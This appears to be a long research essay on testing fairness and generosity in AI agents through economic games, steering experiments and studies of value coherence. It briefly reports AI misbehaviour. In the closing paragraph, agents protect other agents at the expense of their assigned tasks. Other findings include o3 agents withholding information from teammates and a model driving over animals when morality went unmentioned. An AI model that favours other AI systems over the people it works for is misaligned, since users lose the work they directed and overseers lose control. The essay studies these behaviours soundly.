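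This fall is partly arithmetic, because an agent that keeps six points has only four left to give and can't show favouritism above four. If it gives three to its own side and one to the other, the gap is half of what it gave away, not far below the 60% in the free version. Agents with no record to look at kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, so the change in points overstates how much their bias weakened. Chen could settle this by reporting the label effect as a share of the points given.

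Another result avoids the problem. The free version included a sentence telling agents that they would "receive nothing either way". When Chen deleted only that sentence, leaving the payoffs unchanged, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from over half to a quarter. Chen argues that a free choice makes the model more likely to act out its membership of a group.

In the costly version, what the agents had seen others do mattered more than the label. Chen replaced the record of the ten rounds with invented ones. In some, each group favoured itself, and in others the agent's own group favoured its rivals. The last two columns below give favouritism after each kind of record, with the labels hidden and the option to keep points:

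| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | After groups favoured themselves | After own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

GPT-6 Astra looked impartial with records from real play, splitting the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it showed strong favouritism after reading that others had done so. Chen calls it a pure conformist whose even splits in the early rounds created the norm it later followed. This account explains why Astra continued to split evenly but not why it started, so it may have a default of equal shares that a bad example can override. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly refused to copy favouritism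 towards its own, which conformity alone doesn't explain.

Fairness tests should include two versions of the same choice, one in which the model must give something up to be generous and one in which it gives up nothing. The prosocial choice test has only the second version, which may encourage a language model to make a display of kindness. Adding a sacrifice doesn't entirely solve the problem, because losing points may not deter the model. In Chen's experiment, multiplying the number of points didn't change the effects as a proportion of the total, so the option to keep some may have worked mainly as a hint that keeping them was acceptable.

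### Should experimenters hide the design?

If recognition and awareness distort a model's choices, one remedy is to hide the experiment's purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* recommends this, and Cook and colleagues' disguises have the same aim. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue for revealing it instead.

They worry that a model fills in whatever a prompt leaves out, such as the prices of rival products. For example, "The price is $5. Do you buy it?" could be about what happens when an experimenter sets the price at $5, or about what customers do in shops that happen to charge $5. These two questions have different correct answers, so no model, however good, can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

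Adding more detail to the prompt created another problem. When the prompt gave the price of a competing drink, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less, and never when it cost more. Real customers' choices don't depend so strictly on one price comparison.

Gui and Toubia therefore told the models that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range. The models' errors in predicting what people would buy fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement.

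The advice to tell the model the experiment's design doesn't transfer directly to tests of fairness. Gui and Toubia want to know what people would do, and a model acting as an expert may well predict that better if it knows the design. In a test of the model's own behaviour, telling it the design would lead it to comment on the experiment instead of taking part.

The two recommendations are partly compatible, because an experimenter can explain the role of chance without revealing what the study is about. If starting amounts or pay are unequal, the experimenter could state in the prompt that a coin flip decided who got more.

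### Fairness learned from other people

Someone could object that this standard is unreasonable because people also learn fairness from their culture. Affonso cites an average ultimatum offer of 40% across 37 studies in different cultures, while the whale hunters in Indonesia offered 58%. Such differences suggest that people learn at least part of their sense of a fair share from those around them. We don't usually think a woman who shares because her parents taught her to is only pretending to be generous. On this view, learning to share from text shouldn't count against a language model either.

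If a model shares consistently, the fact that it learned to do so from training data shouldn't by itself count against its having a disposition to share. A person who was brought up to be generous is still generous. The same goes for post-training, which resembles the praise and criticism that teach children to share.

But the reply doesn't remove the six confounds, because most of them concern how far the behaviour extends, and this can differ between models that both learned from text. A model that splits money evenly only when it recognizes the dictator game has learned a fact about an experiment. A model that also changes its offer when the fair split changes, shares when it has to give something up, and does so in unfamiliar situations and unsympathetic roles has learned something much closer to what we mean by a disposition to be fair.

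The comparison with upbringing also has a weak point. Children learn to share things they want for themselves, and they live with the consequences of not sharing. A language model learns from descriptions of generous, selfish and dishonest people, and can imitate any of them on request. People can imitate a miser too, but most return to their usual behaviour afterwards. Experimenters can investigate whether a model has a usual way of behaving by checking what it does when no prompt suggests a character and nothing looks like a test.

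## From choices in a test to claims about values

After ruling out a familiar game, a leading word and an assigned character as explanations for a model's choice, an experimenter still has to decide how much can be inferred from that choice about the model's values. In animal tests, that depends largely on the control condition. The table shows which explanations each control separates and whether the AI version of the test kept that control.

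| Paradigm | What the animal control isolates | Did the AI version keep it? | What researchers found with AI | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pay | An empty cage separates a response to the partner from disappointment about the food | No, and nobody has run the full test | Some models gave up a point to finish ahead of another model | These models chose to finish ahead in this game |
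| Ultimatum and dictator games | Comparing the games separates generosity from fear of refusal | Partly, as the main studies ran one game each | Offers ranged from nothing to nearly everything, depending on the model, role and stakes | A model made this offer in this role |
| Prosocial choice test | An empty compartment separates helping from liking the fuller tray | No | Yadav and colleagues found that teams of o3 agents reached 17% of the ceiling, although sharing lost them nothing | o3 withheld information in this game |
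| Helping at a cost | A recipient with no need separates helping from habit | Partly, with hay bales in place of animals | GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of animals and 70% of bales when told that morality counted | Under that instruction, the model treated animals differently from hay |
| Third-party punishment | The same theft with another victim separates concern for others from anger at one's own loss | Partly, as one study changed the victim but also the offence | Models punished most 16:14 splits | These models punished unequal splits in this game |
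| Feeding a hungry partner (agents trained or built without human text) | A partner that is already fed separates a response to need from indiscriminate giving | Yes | Helping stopped when the researcher cut the link between the partner's distress and the agent's own | A known internal cause produced the helping |

A missing control leaves a stronger claim untested but doesn't refute it. Researchers sometimes call the simpler explanation the "null hypothesis", which implies that it should stand until somebody disproves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that makes sense in a statistical test, where the null hypothesis is only that the condition made no difference. But rival explanations of behaviour each need their own supporting reasons, including the explanation that a model is only copying its training text.

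### A ladder of claims

Claims about an AI agent's fairness can be ranked by how much they assert:

1. The model made this choice here. This needs enough runs to estimate a rate, with the options in every order and errors counted separately.
2. It chooses similarly across wordings and scenarios. This needs many independent descriptions of the same payoffs.
3. Its choice responds to the other's outcome. This needs a control that changes only what the other gets.
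4. Its choices in the test predict its conduct in real tasks. This needs a record of both, for models that played no part in designing the test.
5. The choice comes from an identifiable internal cause. This needs an experiment that changes something inside the model.
6. The system values fairness. This needs most of the above, and a decision about what "the system" is.

A study can skip a step, for example by finding the internal cause of a choice that a model makes only under one wording.

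All the language-model cases in the table support the claim that a model made a certain choice in a certain test. The unequal-pay experiments and the team game support only that claim. HarvestBench, the tractor simulation, comes closest to showing a response to another's outcome, but Terra drove over every animal in its way when the instructions didn't mention morality. In the punishment games, models responded to whether a split was unequal but hardly to how much the victim lost. Researchers have found internal features that change a small model's offers in the dictator game, although those offers also depend heavily on wording. The behaviour of agents trained or built without human text has known internal causes, but their worlds are too simple for that behaviour to predict conduct in real tasks.

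### Changing the story and changing the outcome

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* shows how much wording matters. It uses seven games, each with 40 descriptions that change the story but not the payoffs.

The researchers used total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how poorly a formula fitted to some descriptions worked for a new one. At a distance of 0.5, using that formula instead of one fitted to the new description could change the average of some 0-to-1 score by as much as 0.5. The average distance was 0.052 for a choice between lotteries, 0.480 for the ultimatum game and 0.525 for the dictator game. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the distance on average, but increased it by 0.093 in the ultimatum game.

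So the games used to study fairness were among those where wording mattered most. But 0.525 is a worst-case distance, and it doesn't mean that offers changed by half. The researchers sorted predictions into bins, so a small shift could move many predictions from one bin to the next. Some of the stories may also have changed what is fair, as the currency trade did.

To test for a response to the other's outcome, an experimenter should do the reverse and keep the story while changing what the other player gets. One way is a dictator game with a multiplier, in which each dollar given becomes m dollars for the recipient. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who is ahead loses 1 by giving a dollar but narrows the gap by 1 + m. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

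β > 1 / (1 + m)

and the player should stop when the totals are equal, at 100/(1 + m) out of $100.

| Multiplier | β needed to give anything | Gift that makes the totals equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | $80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | $20 |

A model that gives $50 at every multiplier is probably repeating a familiar answer. A model that maximizes the combined total would give everything at a multiplier of 4 and nothing at 0.25. Either that pattern or the one in the table would show that the model takes the recipient's outcome into account, but only the table's pattern fits a dislike of inequality.

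### Predicting how agents work together

A company choosing an agent would want a fairness test to predict how the agent behaves at work. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report, for example on how several species' populations affect one another. All the teams on a project shared one budget.

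Another model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much each grade changed when a model's behaviour in a game increased by one standard deviation, after adjusting for model size and general ability:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the laziest player limits everyone's payoff | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
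| Contributing to avoid a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contributing to the group's pot | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from it when others can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Withdrawing from a shared pool to improve one's own work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable property of models, distinct from general ability. Models' choices in the games do seem to predict something about their later work, but the table doesn't show that more cooperative models do better. Models that contributed more to the group's pot wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

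The withdrawal result is the most consistent, and Kumar and colleagues link it to conserving resources. However, the rules of that game make low withdrawals an odd sign of cooperation. There are two groups of five, and each agent's quality is its withdrawal divided by 10. A group's output depends on the product of its members' qualities and on how much of the pool of 200 remains. If all ten agents withdraw 5, each group produces

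1000 × (150/200) × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23

which is below the 50 needed for success. If they all withdraw 6, each group produces about 54. An agent that withdraws very little can therefore make the whole project fail.

The two largest numbers in the table also look unreliable. They are the estimated effects on quality of nearly the same behaviour, taking from a shared resource with and without the threat of punishment, yet one is +0.651 and the other is -0.520. Regressions often produce large opposite effects when two measures are too similar to separate. The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the 3,473 combinations of model and condition come from only 41 models, and the formula has no term for other differences between the models.

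Kumar and colleagues call their result an association and don't claim that cooperativeness caused better reports. An association could still help a company screen agents. To show that it does, researchers would need to predict the results of new models before running them.

A test may predict behaviour in a task better when the test resembles the task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared 15 standard preference tests with three dilemmas about shared resources. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict choices in the dilemmas, but a formula fitted to one dilemma helped to predict choices in the others.

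The formula estimates both what an agent values and how imperfectly it acts on those values. It includes weights on the agent's own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and allows for habits such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last action. This helps in interpreting selfish behaviour, because an agent that exhausts a shared resource may not care about the others, or may have failed to foresee the result.

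### What models say about themselves

Questionnaires have predicted models' behaviour poorly. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks. Models that scored as less sexist tended to write more stereotyped reference letters. Morality scores had at best a weak positive link with the advice models gave on everyday dilemmas.

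Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested altruism in 24 models. On average, the models rated their own altruism at 77.5% of the maximum but chose the option that benefited others in 65.6% of trials. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap". But a score of 77.5% on a rating scale isn't a prediction that the model will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time, so the difference means little.

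Models that rated themselves as more altruistic made somewhat more altruistic choices (r = 0.36), but the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes zero. Some of the choices were poor measures of selfishness. In one, models had to say whether a friend should swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and telling the friend to wait may simply be good safety advice.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between the values that ten models endorsed and the values their choices expressed, and a similarly weak match in 47 people. This gap is a reason to test behaviour directly, but it isn't unique to models.

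### Changing a model's generosity from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the internal cause of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was generous, and 22.1% when told it was selfish.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many features. A feature often corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as splitting something equally. The researchers compared generous and selfish prompts in nine versions, with different sums and wording, and looked for features whose activity differed in the same direction in all nine. From these they kept the 2,048 most strongly linked to the difference between the prompts, or 0.024% of all features.

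The researchers then tested whether the features affected the choice. While the model processed the generous prompt, they replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing 328 randomly chosen unclassified features cut it by 0.6 points.

Finally, the researchers combined the differences into a steering vector, a pattern they could add to the model's activity while it read a neutral prompt. The vector worked in other games too. In a trust game, where one player decides how much money to invest with another, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three number puzzles.

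These interventions are much stronger evidence than finding a feature that merely accompanies generosity, because a model may not act on information it represents. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes agents whose internal activity contained information about which action would turn out better, but which didn't reliably use it to choose. The altruism study, by contrast, shows that changing certain features is enough to change what the model gives.

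It doesn't show that those features produce the model's usual offer. To test that, the researchers could switch the features off under the neutral prompt, without pushing them towards either extreme. If the model still gave 46.4%, something else would be causing its usual offer.

The features may also have more to do with selfishness than with altruism. The selfish prompt lowered giving by 24.3 points from the neutral level, while the generous prompt raised it by only 2.7. About 90% of the contrast used to find the features therefore came from the word "selfish". Of the features the researchers could link to a strategy, 67.4% promoted self-interested words such as "zero" and "minimal". The steering vector, like the control vectors made from instructions to be fair or rational, may be an internal version of an instruction to play a role.

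The puzzles are a weak check on whether steering merely changes the numbers a model gives, because each has one correct answer, which a model may keep giving even when steered. A better check would be to ask the model for a number that has no correct answer and affects no one, such as how many of 100 identical beads to put in the left-hand box. The researchers also steered the model in dictator games with multipliers of 0.25 and 4. Comparing its unsteered gifts in those two games would help show whether it responds to what the recipient gets.

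### Do models have stable preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that AI models develop something like a value system as they get larger. Its researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the choices, giving each outcome a single score. The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices were more consistent when the wording changed.

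Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that it is easy to fit scores to a fixed list of choices. They propose a harder test, in which a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

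| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

A small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, even if the model's preference is otherwise clear, but a model that ignores the improvements and chooses every version equally often passes. The percentages therefore don't measure how many of a model's preferences are stable. They do show that a good fit to one list of choices isn't enough to establish a value system, which matters for fairness tests that rely on a single set of payoffs.

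A model's preferences may also be stable while it plays one character but change when it plays another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in Gemma-3-27B that predicted which tasks the model would choose. When they added the pattern to one of two tasks and subtracted it from the other, the model chose the first about 99% of the time, and doing the reverse lowered this to about 1%. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

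Harmless tasks scored higher on the pattern than harmful ones when the model played its usual assistant character, but lower when it played an evil character. The pattern also controlled choices for all six of the other characters tested, so it seems to track what the current character favours. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences common to all the characters, though a different method might find one.

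### Model, character or conversation?

If preferences change with the character, anyone who claims that "the system values fairness" has to say which system they mean. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates. One is the trained model, which can produce both a saint and a miser. Another is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which computers run it. A third is a character, such as the helpful assistant, either within one conversation or wherever the model plays it.

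Philosophers disagree about which candidate to choose. David Chalmers favours a "thread", which continues even if the company switches to a different model halfway through a conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for any lasting subject to exist. Beckmann and Butlin answer that a model passes forward much richer information about earlier words than the transcript contains. They defend the single conversation as a candidate but also find the two character-based views promising.

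A fairness test can support different conclusions about a trained model and the assistant character it plays. Suppose a model shares equally as the assistant but keeps everything when told to play a miser. This counts against the claim that the model is fair, but not against the claim that the assistant is, because the experimenter has replaced the assistant with another character.

If each conversation is a separate subject, 200 fresh runs are 200 subjects making one choice each. Even if they all choose the same thing, this doesn't show that any of them has a stable preference. To test for that, the experimenter would have to ask for several choices in one conversation, and earlier answers might then influence later ones.

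Fairness also requires a distinction between oneself and others. In the team game run by Yadav and colleagues, all ten agents were copies of one model. An o3 agent that withheld information was withholding it from nine others if each agent counts as a separate subject. But if the subject is the trained model, o3 was withholding information from itself, which would be a failure of coordination more than of generosity.

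There is also disagreement about what it takes to value something. Beckmann and Butlin describe interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On that view, evidence that a model acts fairly across many real tasks could be enough. Representationalists would also need evidence of a state inside the model that plays the role of a desire. None of the language-model cases meets either standard yet. Calling an agent functionally fair avoids the dispute, but it still requires evidence that the agent reliably acts fairly.

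### What would the right result be?

Researchers often judge models by how closely they match people, but what people do can differ from what they consider appropriate. The altruism study cites an average gift of about 28% in human dictator games, although people generally regard an equal split as the most appropriate. Llama's 46.4% is therefore far too generous if the standard is what people give, but close to ideal if it is what they consider appropriate.

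People also apply different norms to machines. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in total in the UK and the US. In the first, participants rated how appropriate it was to divide £10 in each of 11 ways. Half read that a person had made the division, and the other half read that the person had left it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure shared expectations more than private opinions.

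People rated the offers as less appropriate when they came from a machine, though their view of the best division didn't change. In the second experiment, an ultimatum game, they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than the same offer from a person. But they thought it no less appropriate for a machine than for a person to reject an unfair offer. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people hold machines to different norms for dividing money, but don't object to machines enforcing fairness.

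The lower ratings may partly reflect disapproval of the person who left the decision to a machine. To separate dislike of delegation from dislike of machines, a third group could read that the person had asked another person to decide. Whatever the reason, people might still see an agent as less fair than a human even if it made the same offers as a typical human.

The right result also depends on the agent's job. An agent negotiating for a client shouldn't give away half the client's money to a stranger, while one dividing a bonus among a team probably should start from equal shares. Helping another AI can also conflict with a user's instructions. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* covers a study in which agents protected other agents at the expense of their assigned tasks. A test that rewarded more helping would count that behaviour as a success. The experimenter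 therefore has to decide in advance whose interests the agent should serve and how much it may give up for them.
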